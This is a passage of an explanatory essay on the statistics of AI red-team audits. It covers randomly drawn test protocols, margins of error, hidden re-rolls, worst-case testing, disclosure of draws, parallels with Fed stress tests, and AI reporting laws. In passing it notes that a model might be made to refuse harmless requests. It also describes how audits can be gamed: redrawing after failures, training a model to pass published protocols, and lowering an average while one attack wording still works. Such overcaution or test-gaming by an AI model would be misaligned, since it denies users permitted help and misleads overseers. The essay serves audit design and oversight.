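The right figure depends mostly on how violations would happen. For deliberate misuse, 8.8% is the most relevant, because someone trying to misuse the model will look for the attack that works. If violations happen by accident in ordinary use, an average makes more sense, weighted by how often each protocol's situation arises. A company that will use the model only for the kind of work protocol 4 covers can reasonably look at the 1% figure.

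Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down, before measuring anything, what counts as a violation and which mix of harmful requests the rate is meant to represent. A menu with published weights is one way to specify the mix. Without such a statement, a developer that draws protocol 4 can present that protocol's 1% as the model's violation rate, and readers may think it is the average or even the worst case.

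### Why one draw gives no margin of error

With equal odds, the drawn rate is an unbiased estimate of the menu average, which means only that it would average 2.0% over many draws. No single draw in version C comes close to 2%, because five of the six possible results are at least one percentage point too low and the sixth is 6.8 percentage points too high.

The standard deviation of the six rates is about 3.1 percentage points, but the auditor can't estimate this from one draw. If the die picks protocol 4, the auditor finds a rate of about 1%, the same result as in version C or if all six rates were 1%.

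A long test can hide the problem. With 2,000 attempts under protocol 4, the auditor can report 1% with a margin of about 0.4 points either way. That margin accounts for chance variation between attempts under protocol 4, but leaves out the variation that comes from which protocol was drawn.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of error for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. If an evaluator samples M tasks independently and runs each of them N times, then

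variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance of a single run / N) / M

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. In one of their simulations, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error (the typical error of the average) was 0.073. An analyst who treated all 400 runs as separate tasks would have reported 0.025, about a third of that.

Protocols can take the place of tasks in the formula. A single draw means that M is 1, and the typical errors in version C, in percentage points, are then:

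| Attempts under the drawn protocol | Error from the attempts | Error from the draw | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

An auditor who wants the menu average would do far better to split 2,000 attempts evenly among all six protocols. The typical error falls to 0.3 points, and the roughly 333 attempts under protocol 6 produce about 29 violations, too many to overlook easily. However, every protocol then has to be set up, which is easy when the protocols are automated but much harder when each needs its own team of experts.

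If the auditor can run only two protocols, the second draw at least makes it possible to estimate the spread. Half the squared difference between the rates from two different protocols, minus the part that comes from sampling error within each test, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the six rates. This variance uses the usual divisor of five, which makes the standard deviation 3.3 instead of 3.1.

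The estimate is still poor. Ten of the 15 possible pairs leave out protocol 6 and give an estimated spread of at most 0.6 points, while the five that include it give at least 5.5. When one protocol is very different from the rest, a few draws will either miss it or give it too much weight.

Even running every test on the menu measures a model only on those tests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, make a similar distinction for question-and-answer tests between "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

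*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) takes the narrower view that in auditing it is natural to treat a fixed set of test items as the whole population, because evaluators often construct the set in advance. This suits a menu that an auditor wrote by hand, because six handpicked protocols are not a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

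### Should the draw supply the probabilities?

Calling the drawn rate unbiased takes the design-based side in an old dispute about where the probabilities in an analysis come from. In design-based inference, they come from the random draw. The six violation rates are fixed but unknown, and only the die roll is random. In model-based inference, the probabilities come from an assumed model of how results arise, for example that all six rates come from one bell-shaped distribution. The analyst uses that model to predict the rates nobody measured.

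Both sides can accept drawing the protocol by lot. The University of Cambridge's *The origin of randomization* cites Cox's 2009 list of three roles for randomisation, the first of which is avoiding bias in a way that convinces the public. The two sides disagree about whether to use the draw's probabilities in the analysis afterwards.

R. A. Fisher's randomisation test relies only on the random draw. Suppose testers have eight attack scenarios and want to know whether a new filter helps. They pick four at random to run with the filter and run the other four without it. All four unfiltered attacks succeed and all four filtered ones fail. If the filter made no difference, the same four scenarios would have succeeded whichever way the draw went. There are 70 ways to choose four scenarios out of eight, so the chance that the draw left exactly those four unfiltered is 1/70, or about 1.4%. The test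 doesn't require any assumptions about how attacks succeed or whether the eight scenarios represent any others.

Survey statisticians use a similar tool, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each measurement by its chance of being selected. To estimate the menu average from one draw, an auditor divides the drawn protocol's rate by six times that protocol's probability of being drawn. With equal odds, this leaves the rate unchanged. Suppose protocol 6 is expensive, so the auditor gives it a 5% chance and each of the others 19%. Drawing protocol 4, which has a 1% rate, then gives an estimate of about 0.9%, while drawing protocol 6, which has an 8.8% rate, gives about 29%. The estimates still average 2.0% over many draws, but an auditor would struggle to justify reporting an average of 29% for a menu with no rate above 8.8%.

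The statistician Debabrata Basu made this kind of result famous in 1971 with a story about a circus owner who wants a rough total weight for 50 elephants. The owner plans to weigh only Sambo, who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. A statistician persuades the owner to use a random draw instead, which gives Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight, which is unbiased, is then 100/99 of Sambo's weight if Sambo is drawn, or 4,900 times the weight of any other elephant drawn. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) plots all the possible results and shows that this estimate is always far from the true total, while the owner's crude method comes very close.

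The story is partly about badly chosen odds. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works well when the chance of selecting something is roughly proportional to its size. If the odds in version C were exactly proportional to the true rates, protocol 6 would have a 73% chance of being drawn, and every draw would give an estimate of 2.0%. Nobody knows the true rates in advance, but results from the previous model could be a guide. An auditor interested in the average should therefore give higher odds to protocols that are likely to find violations, which also makes the draw less likely to miss the worst one.

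Basu's deeper objection applies whatever the odds are. The auditor chose the probabilities, so the draw is ancillary, and an analyst who conditions on it has no reason to use those probabilities. V. P. Godambe reached a related conclusion in 1966. Sugden and Smith (1984) cite both for the view that the randomisation distribution has no role in purely model-based inference.

As Rao (2004) explains, Godambe showed that the likelihood in a survey is "flat" over the unobserved values. In version C, for example, a result from protocol 4 is just as probable whether protocol 6 has a rate of 0% or 50%. According to University of Oslo lecture notes, two sampling methods that produce the same sample have proportional likelihoods, so anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must ignore the sampling method and needs a model to say anything about the unobserved values.

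A statistical model of how the protocols relate can bias the estimate. An auditor who draws protocol 4 and assumes that the other five are much like it will put the average near 1%, half its true value. The auditor can't detect this error from a single result, and choosing the protocol by lot doesn't correct it.

### Lehmann and Scholz, and Vovk

Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, accept that conditioning on an ancillary statistic usually seems reasonable, and they find it appealing in a version of Cox's example with two workers of different quality. But they point out that a random selection with known probabilities is always ancillary, so the conditionality principle would require analysts to condition on the sample or arrangement selected, "thus largely vitiating the purposes of randomization". They describe this as a difficulty and leave it unresolved.

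Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, goes further and counts it as a failure of the principle. In Vovk's main example, a long series of randomly sampled cases each consists of two numbers, x and y. No value of x has occurred twice, but y has equalled x every time. Given a new x, most people would confidently predict that y will equal it. They are relying on the new case coming from the same source as the old ones. An analyst who treats every x as fixed, as Fisher recommended, can no longer rely on this and can say nothing about the new y. Vovk calls this a "really bad failure" and the loss of deliberate randomisation in clinical trials a comparable one.

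A long menu gives the same result. If an auditor draws 20 protocols at random, the chance that the model passes the first 19 and fails the last is at most 1 in 20, because a lone failure is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. This argument relies on the random draw. It no longer applies once the auditor conditions on which protocol came up in each draw, because the last one could be a test the model was always going to fail.

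Vovk still finds conditioning very compelling in Cox's example, where two instruments measure the same thing. An analyst there loses nothing by ignoring the draw's probabilities, because the reading bears directly on the quantity of interest. When six protocols measure different things, the draw is the only link between the protocol that testers ran and the five they didn't, unless someone supplies a model. The draw is ancillary in both cases. An auditor can therefore, without contradiction, condition on the draw to estimate the rate under the drawn protocol and use its probabilities to estimate the menu average.

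Some of Basu's contemporaries resisted the first step. *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011) reprints a 1980 exchange about the randomisation test. Basu asked why the significance level should change if the researcher had drawn from a shorter list of arrangements. In the filter example, a list of ten would raise the level from 1.4% to 10% with the same data. Oscar Kempthorne, who had developed much of the theory, accepted this because a researcher who cares how a procedure performs over repeated use has good reason to want many equally likely arrangements. When Basu called the outcome of the draw ancillary, Kempthorne answered "Yes and no", arguing that nobody should call anything ancillary without knowing the right probability model.

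In the same exchange, David Hinkley replied more constructively that an ancillary statistic is meant to identify "the set of comparable cases" against which to judge a result. Conditioning on every detail of the draw can shrink that set to a single case, which Hinkley thought often unnecessary and sometimes foolish.

### Conditioning on part of the draw

Conditional randomisation tests put Hinkley's idea into practice. *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* (Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) divides the possible arrangements into groups and compares the result only with arrangements in the same group as the one drawn. If the false-alarm rate is at most 5% in each group, it is at most 5% overall.

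Suppose four of the eight scenarios in the filter example involve hacking and four involve fraud, and hacking attacks succeed more often. An uneven draw could then make the filter look better or worse than it is. The testers can group the 70 arrangements by the number of hacking scenarios that run without the filter:

| Hacking scenarios without the filter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
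| Possible arrangements | 1 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 1 |
| Smallest possible p-value | 1 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/16 | 1 |

With an even split, four successes without the filter and none with it give a p-value of 1/36, or 2.8%. With three hacking scenarios on one side, the same result gives 6.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level. No result can be significant at that level unless its group has at least 20 arrangements. If all four hacking scenarios run without the filter, nobody can separate the filter's effect from the difference between hacking and fraud, and the p-value of 1 correctly reflects this.

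Testers must fix the groups before they see any outcomes, as in Jack Kiefer's method of quoting error rates by group. A subtler mistake, which Pashley, Basse and Miratrix (2021) warn about in *Conditional As-If Analyses in Randomized Experiments*, is to compare the result with all arrangements at least as well balanced as the one drawn. This isn't true conditioning, because the sets for different draws overlap instead of dividing the arrangements into separate groups, so the stated error rates may be wrong.

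They also argue that conditioning is meant to make an analysis more relevant, and that it won't make results more precise on average. If coin tosses put one person in the treatment group and 99 in the control group, a conditional analysis gives a wider margin of error than it would for a 50–50 split.

For a protocol lottery, this approach needs several draws. With only one, a group that fixes the protocol contains only that protocol, so there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose a menu has ten hacking protocols with violation rates of about 1% and ten conversation protocols with rates of about 5%, and the auditor draws four. The true average is 3%. If three of the four are hacking protocols, their simple average is only 2%. The auditor can correct for this by averaging the two kinds separately and giving each half the weight, which gives 3%. The draw within each kind is still random, so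 this remains a design-based estimate. But with only one conversation protocol, the auditor can't estimate the spread among conversation protocols.

### What each school would report in version B

In version B, a hazardous model fails three of the six protocols. Suppose nobody involved in the audit knows which three. The chance of a false pass is 1/2 before the roll. Once the die shows a five, the chance is either 0 or 1, because protocol 5 either catches this hazard or misses it, but the auditor can't tell which. If the model passes, auditors of different schools would report different things:

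| Approach | Report after a pass on protocol 5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design-based | "This lottery passes half of all models that fail three of the six protocols." | The fairness of the die |
| Conditional, without a model | "The model passed protocol 5. Its results on the other five are unknown." | The test alone |
| Model-based | "Given what we know about protocol 5, the probability that this model is hazardous is now 17%." | A judgement about what protocol 5 detects |

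The 17% comes from an auditor who starts with a 20% suspicion and thinks protocol 5 is a light test, with only a 20% chance of being one that catches the hazard. If the die had picked a protocol with an 80% chance, a pass would have lowered the suspicion to about 5%. An auditor with no opinion about the protocols would give each an even chance and arrive at 11%, the same answer as someone who used the lottery's 1/2. But that auditor's 1/2 reflects ignorance about protocol 5 and should change as soon as somebody learns more about it, while the lottery's 1/2 is fixed by the die.

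Each statement is correct, but the design-based one is the easiest to misread. A reader could take it to mean that this model had an even chance of escaping detection under protocol 5, which is false for every possible model in version B. The conditional statement is harder to misread in that way, but it is little help to a regulator on the other five protocols. For a release decision, the model-based figure is the most useful if the auditor can defend the judgement behind it, and the developer will have an obvious interest in disputing it.

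Lang (2015) argues in *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* that the choice of method in an experiment depends on whether the researcher wants to learn about the units in the sample, the population they came from, or the process that generates the results, and on which assumptions are reasonable. Similarly, an auditor who has decided which of the three violation rates matters has settled much of the argument about methods.

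### Comparing models that drew different protocols

Suppose a developer's old model has the rates in version C, and its new model has half the old rate under every protocol. The new model is twice as safe by all three estimands. If each model gets its own fair draw, the new one still shows a higher violation rate in 9 of the 36 possible combinations of protocols, and the two tie in another 4. Both models also have a five-in-six chance of passing a 2% limit, because each fails only under protocol 6, where the old model's rate is 8.8% and the new model's is 4.4%.

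Giving both models the same drawn protocol solves this problem, since the new model then shows half the rate every time. If several models are released at about the same time, the auditor can make one draw for all of them, provided every developer has frozen its model first. If the releases are months apart, the auditor can also run the newly drawn protocol on the old model, if the developer has kept a copy. This doubles the cost of testing, but it is probably the cleanest way to check whether a new release is safer than the last.

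Some effects of the draw remain even under a shared protocol. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain that a condition cancels out of a comparison only if it affects all the models equally. They analysed results from 22 benchmarks for AI agents, focusing on scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Their reliability measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things compared.

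For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models themselves, across different scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would have raised the models' reliability by no more than about 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. These benchmarks measure ability more than safety, but the lesson for a menu is much the same as in version C, that several short protocols usually support a comparison better than one long one.

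The auditor can also compare models on a core test that every model takes, and use the drawn protocols only to decide whether each model passes. However, developers can prepare for the core test, so a model may improve on it without improving elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend checking the grader's accuracy separately for each model, because scores on a shared test aren't comparable if the grader is harsher on one model.

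Hierarchical models can combine results from the core with results from different draws. In a simple version, each AI model has a general tendency to produce violations, each protocol has a severity, and the two add up on the log-odds scale. Suppose model X has a violation rate of 2% on the core and 1% on protocol 4, while model Y has a rate of 1% on the core and never took protocol 4. Y's odds of a violation on the core are about half of X's, so the statistical model predicts a rate of about 0.5% for Y on protocol 4.

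The prediction assumes that Y has no special weakness to the attacks in protocol 4, but a safety test is supposed to find out whether it does. The comparison also needs some overlap in the protocols used. If X took only protocol 4 and showed 1%, and Y took only protocol 5 and showed 3%, then Y may be three times as dangerous or protocol 5 may be three times as harsh. Hardy and colleagues note that a hierarchical model will still produce an estimate here, but the estimate comes from its starting assumptions because the data can't connect X's result to Y's.

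These models also pull unusual results towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as an advantage when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. In one of its examples, a simpler method failed to detect a real difference between two AI models because its interval for the difference, −5.9 to +1.0 points, included zero.

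In safety testing, the same feature can hide a problem. Suppose testers find 9 violations in 100 attempts under protocol 6, and the analyst's starting assumption counts as another 100 attempts at a 2% rate. The estimate drops from 9% to 5.5%. With 176 violations in 2,000 attempts, it would drop only from 8.8% to about 8.5%. An auditor who uses such a model should therefore check the raw counts too, particularly for small tests with alarming results.

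### Auditing the worst case

A developer can also easily improve an average score without making the model much safer. Suppose a dangerous request works 10% of the time in each of five wordings, and the developer trains the model to always refuse four of them. The average falls to 2%, which meets the release limit, but anyone who tries the fifth wording still succeeds 10% of the time.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this problem in audits of systems that recommend online content. A platform can show users the same harmful message in whichever wording an automated detector scores lowest. They propose grouping wordings that mean the same thing and giving every wording the highest score in its group, so that the platform gains nothing by switching between them. They prove that if all wordings in a group must share a score, any lower score would understate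 at least one of them.

In the worked example, every harmful group contains at least one wording that scores 0.85 or more. If the platform's average score under the new rule is at most 0.20, harmful content can make up at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of what it shows. Under the old rule, one harmful wording scored only 0.10, so the same calculation gives a limit of 200%, which is useless. The guarantee depends on grouping the wordings correctly, and the tests used artificial data. For a red-team menu, the method fits variants of one attack better than attacks with different aims.

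A lottery is poorly suited to finding the worst case across the whole menu, because it usually misses the protocol with the highest rate. In version C, the highest rate among the drawn protocols averages 2.0% with one draw, 3.5% with two and 4.9% with three. The highest rate on the menu is 8.8%, and the auditor is certain to find it only by running all six protocols. An auditor concerned about the worst case should therefore run a short version of every protocol if possible, and use the draw to choose which ones to run at full length.

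But short tests make false alarms more likely. If a model has a true rate of 1% under all six protocols and testers make 100 attempts with each, there is about a 39% chance that at least one protocol shows a rate above 2%. When that happens, the auditor can run that protocol at full length before blocking the release.

The test with the highest violation rate may also measure the least serious harm. In version C, protocol 6 might test for rude language, while protocol 1 tests for help with biological weapons. A sensible auditor would set a separate limit for each, say 10% for rude language and 0.1% for help with biological weapons. The model would then pass protocol 6 with a rate of 8.8% and fail protocol 1 with a rate of 0.2%.

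## What should the audit report say about the draw?

The report should list the protocol that testers ran, the menu it came from, the odds, and every draw that anyone made. Readers need this information to know whether the draw was honest. Once they know it was, they can leave it out of their calculations, because an honest draw gives no information about the model and the conditional error rate depends only on the protocol.

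### When the draw cancels out

Bayes' rule shows when a reader can ignore the draw. The odds of hazard are the probability that the model is hazardous divided by the probability that it is safe, and

odds after the test = odds before × selection ratio × result ratio

The selection ratio is the chance of picking this protocol if the model is hazardous, divided by the chance of picking it if the model is safe. The result ratio is the chance of getting the observed result under that protocol if the model is hazardous, divided by the chance of getting it if the model is safe.

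The hospital starts with a 20% suspicion that the model in version A has a 3% violation rate rather than 1%, which gives odds of 0.25. With a fair coin, the selection ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio would also be 1 if the lottery picked the expert protocol only a tenth of the time (0.1/0.1). After a pass on the expert protocol, the result ratio is 0.42/0.92, and the suspicion falls to about 10%.

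Now suppose the developer secretly controls the coin and knows its model's violation rate. It leaves the coin fair if the rate is 1%, but makes it pick the experts 90% of the time if the rate is 3%. The choice of the experts, the weaker test, is then evidence that the rate is 3%. The selection ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the same pass lowers the suspicion only to 17%.

Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, calls a selection mechanism "ignorable" if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Otherwise, a Bayesian analysis has to model the selection. Rubin was writing about how researchers assign treatments, but the results of protocols that nobody ran are much the same kind of missing data.

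*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions for ignoring the selection in a Bayesian or likelihood analysis. The first is that the selection process has no built-in connection to the quantity of interest. The crooked coin in version A breaks this condition because its bias depends on the violation rate. The second is that the chance that certain results are missing doesn't depend on what those results would have been. The developer in version B breaks this condition by running all six protocols in private and then naming protocol 5.

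The problem in version B is easy to miss because the selection ratio can be 1. Outsiders who don't know which three protocols the hazardous model fails may think the developer is as likely to choose protocol 5 for a safe model as for a hazardous one. The damage appears in the result ratio, which rises from 1/2 to 1 because the developer only names tests that the model passes.

An analysis based on error rates also requires that the selection not depend on the results testers observed. Even then, Rubin notes, its inferences are generally conditional on which data are missing. In a protocol lottery, this means they are conditional on the test that was run, which is also the right basis for judging a single model.

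A deliberate choice can also be ignorable. Suppose an auditor always runs the protocol on which the previous model did worst, and those results are public. The choice then depends only on recorded values, so readers can ignore it as safely as they could ignore a die roll, provided the report states the rule.

Even Bayesians who see no need to randomise for their own benefit may want to do so for someone else's. *Tour III Auditing* (Mayo, 2018) describes an example by Berry and Kadane. Dan wants a fair estimate of how well two treatments work, while Phyllis, a doctor, wants to give each patient the treatment that seems best. Dan should prefer random allocation if he thinks there is any chance that Phyllis is allocating patients unequally. A regulator is in Dan's position when a developer has views about which test to run, but it benefits from a draw only if it can confirm that the draw took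 place.

### What a hidden re-roll does to a pass

Suppose the developer in version B quietly redraws once from the full menu whenever the model fails. The hazardous model passes the first test half the time, and passes the second in half of the remaining cases, so its chance of a false pass is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2), or 3/4. A safe model always passes. The evidence from a pass, measured as a safe model's chance of passing divided by a hazardous model's, falls from 2 to 1.33. More redraws weaken it further:

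| Hidden redraws allowed | Chance of a false pass | Evidence from a pass | A 20% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 16% |
| 2 | 7/8 | 1.14 | 18% |
| 5 | 63/64 | 1.02 | just under 20% |

Disclosing the failed run changes the conclusion. In version B, a safe model passes all six protocols, so a reader who learns that the model failed protocol 2 before passing protocol 5 knows it is hazardous.

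The possibility of a hidden redraw also weakens the evidence an honest developer can offer. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer would redraw after a failure should put the chance of a false pass at 57.5%, which reduces the strength of the evidence from 2 to about 1.7. A developer with a safe model therefore has a reason to want the draw recorded.

Statisticians who care about error rates can object to a hidden re-roll, and so can those who accept the likelihood principle, even though they ignore stopping rules. The developer has withheld a test result. Someone who sees the failed run will include it in the likelihood, and someone who suspects that failures go unreported can work out how probable a reported pass is. Mayo imagines a harder case, in which a drug company executive finds no benefit on ten planned measures, then searches the data until a subgroup shows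 one. The executive's defenders say that the intention to keep searching is irrelevant to what the data show, and Mayo complains that a statistician who considers error rates irrelevant has no direct answer to this defence.

Some re-rolls are harmless. In *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, Sarfati and Vilfort (2026) study researchers who depart from a registered plan after seeing their data. They recommend reporting the "deviation set", meaning all the results that would have led the researcher to depart from the plan, and correcting the analysis for it. No correction is necessary if the reason for departing had nothing to do with the data. Otherwise, the correction can be large when the result is near the edge of the deviation set, and is small when it is well inside.

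The audit report should say whether the protocol lottery was re-rolled and what would have triggered a re-roll. The report needs only a sentence on a power cut before the first attempt. But if a server fails after 60 attempts under the expert protocol, with two violations found so far, readers need to know whether the testers would also have started again if they had found none.

### What to publish

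Most of the items below are short, and the auditor will already have them if the draw followed a written plan.

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The protocol run, with its limit, grading and stopping rule, and the numbers of attempts and violations | Whether the verdict follows from the rules |
| The menu | Whether easy or near-identical tests filled it |
| Each protocol's probability | Whether the draw favoured weak tests, and whether the lottery's error rate is right |
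| Proof of the draw, with the times of the freeze and the draw | Whether the draw was genuine and came after the freeze |
| Every draw and every test begun, with the reason for any repeat | Whether someone discarded an unwelcome result |
| Menu protocols that the developer had already run on this model | How far it could have prepared |
| The conditional error rate | How likely the test was to miss a hazardous model |
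| The unconditional error rate, labelled as the lottery's | How well the lottery performs over many audits |

A reader can't verify all of this from the report alone. Nobody can prove that a developer never ran protocol 2 in private, but a signed statement gives a regulator grounds to act if it turns out to be false.

Medical researchers already report randomisation in this kind of detail. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials. It covers who generated the random sequence and how, any restrictions on it, how the researchers concealed it until they assigned the treatments, whether the people enrolling patients had access to it, and any important changes after the trial began. All of these items also apply to a protocol lottery.

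A lottery report also has to list the unused protocols, whereas a trial report doesn't list other trials that the researchers might have run. It also has to record how the draw was made, because that record is the only evidence that the draw was fair. A trial randomises many patients, so readers can look for suspicious differences between the groups, but in a single draw from six protocols, every outcome is equally likely and none looks suspicious.

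In version A, a report on a model that drew the expert protocol could say:

> Testers made 100 attempts under the expert protocol and found one violation, a rate of 1% (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 5.4%). The model therefore met the 2% release limit. On 3 March, after the developer had frozen the model, a coin toss chose between this protocol and an automated one with 2,000 attempts, each with probability 1/2. A recording of the toss is public. There was no other draw, and testers began no other test. The developer states that it had run neither protocol on this model. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would pass the expert protocol 42% of the time. Before the toss, when either protocol could still be chosen, such a model had a 21% chance of passing.

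If the protocols measure different violation rates, the paragraph should also say which one the audit set out to estimate and that testers did not measure the others.

The report should also say when its conclusion expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The conclusion about the model above would lapse as soon as the developer changed its weights, system prompt or filters.

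### The Federal Reserve's argument over secrecy

Publishing the menu of tests lets outsiders judge whether the tests are demanding, but it also helps developers prepare for them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has faced a similar choice. Every year it estimates how well large banks would withstand a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses.

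Under an earlier compromise described in Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, banks knew the date of the balance sheet that the Fed would test, but saw the recession scenario only once they could no longer change their positions, and never saw the Fed's models. The drawn protocol could likewise be published after the model is frozen, since publishing it then can't help the model under test.

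The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the models in full, including their equations and coefficients. The public would comment each year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. The Fed expected outsiders to find flaws, banks to plan better, and investors to judge banks' risks more accurately. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Fed governor Waller supported the proposals and added that disclosure would build confidence in the fairness of the process. The Fed also acknowledged that its models would adapt more slowly and that the whole banking system might come to rely on a single model.

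Another governor, Barr (2025), opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicting that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. Barr also expected banks to object to whatever raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowered them, so the test would gradually weaken. If disclosure proved to be a mistake, the Fed could not "un-disclose" the models. Barr complained that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

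Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, notes that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took more than five years to get its stress-test models through public comment, then never updated them. The tests failed to detect the risks building up before the 2008 financial crisis. A menu of AI red-team tests that needed years of consultation could become outdated even faster, because new kinds of attack keep appearing.

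The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September after a 6–1 vote, reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Banks will still be uncertain about part of the test. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed also simulates a sudden market shock to whatever they held on one particular date. The proposal widened the window for choosing that date from five months to a year, to make it harder for banks to look safe just for the test. These banks will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the final rules, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. This resembles drawing two protocols and requiring a model to pass both. It is too early to tell whether banks will exploit the published models.

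Secrecy can also make those being tested too cautious. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that banks may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing a test they can't see. An AI developer in the same position might make its model refuse harmless requests. Their summary, Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), explains that the best policy depends on the cost of failing. If failing is very costly to the bank, the regulator should set an easy test and reveal nothing about its stress-test model. If failing costs the bank little, a hard test with partial disclosure works better. If banks differ greatly but must all meet the same threshold, revealing everything is better than revealing nothing.

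Leitner and Williams also warn that sample portfolios published to illustrate the Fed's models could attract too many banks to the same investments. Publishing sample questions from a red-team protocol could similarly lead developers to train their models on the samples and neglect everything else.

The parallel is closer for automated protocols than for those that rely on human experts. A bank with the Fed's full model can calculate its result for any portfolio. A developer can do something similar by repeatedly running a published automated protocol, but can't easily do so with an expert one. An auditor can therefore safely reveal more about the expert protocol in version A than about the automated one.

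### Delay, a regulator, or retirement

An auditor who won't publish the full menu straight away can still make it possible to check the audit:

| Approach | Who can check the full protocols, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everyone, after a fixed period | The model has been in use for months |
| Disclosure to a regulator only | The regulator, before release | Everyone else has to trust the regulator |
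| Retiring each protocol after use | Everyone can read the used protocol at once | Someone has to keep writing new ones |

Publishing protocols after a delay works best when they soon go out of date. Fingerprints published before the draw would reveal any later changes to the protocols. But readers would learn that a test was weak too late to influence the model's release.

Material that should never be public can go to a regulator instead. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, argued that published red-team findings might give attackers a blueprint, and proposed that developers send their results and logs of their fixes to a central body. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public then can't tell whether the menu of tests was demanding or lenient, unless the regulator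 publishes its own opinion of it.

Retirement directly addresses the problem of preparation. Suppose that in version B the auditor publishes protocol 1 after using it, and the developer trains its next model to pass that protocol without removing the underlying hazard. If protocol 1 stays on the menu, only two of the six protocols can catch the new model, and its chance of a false pass on one draw is 2/3. Removing protocol 1 lowers that chance to 3/5. Replacing it with a new protocol that would also catch the hazard lowers the chance to 1/2, where it was before. Retirement therefore does little unless the auditor can write good replacements. It also makes new models harder to compare with old ones.

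These approaches work better together. Before the draw, the auditor could publish outlines and fingerprints of all the protocols and let a regulator check the full set. It could then release each protocol's full text when retiring it, leaving out anything dangerous.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws and codes appears to require a developer to disclose a draw, although their general reporting duties cover parts of it.

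Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report describes how evaluators ran and scored their tests, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering answers. But a developer could describe the drawn protocol in full without mentioning the five protocols that weren't drawn, and the public may see only a summary.

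California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that advertised a fair draw but hid a re-roll could well violate this prohibition, though one that published the test result without mentioning a draw probably would not.

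New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The incident-reporting duty is unlikely to reveal a re-roll, which is not ordinarily a safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315 may be the most useful of the four. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover an unreported draw, but an annual audit may come months after the model's release.

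A developer can make these laws more relevant by writing the lottery into its safety framework. In California, large developers must follow their published frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a framework promised to publish every draw, hiding a re-roll would be a legal risk. Where no such law applies, the auditor can put the same promise in its contract with the developer, and both should sign the contract before the draw.
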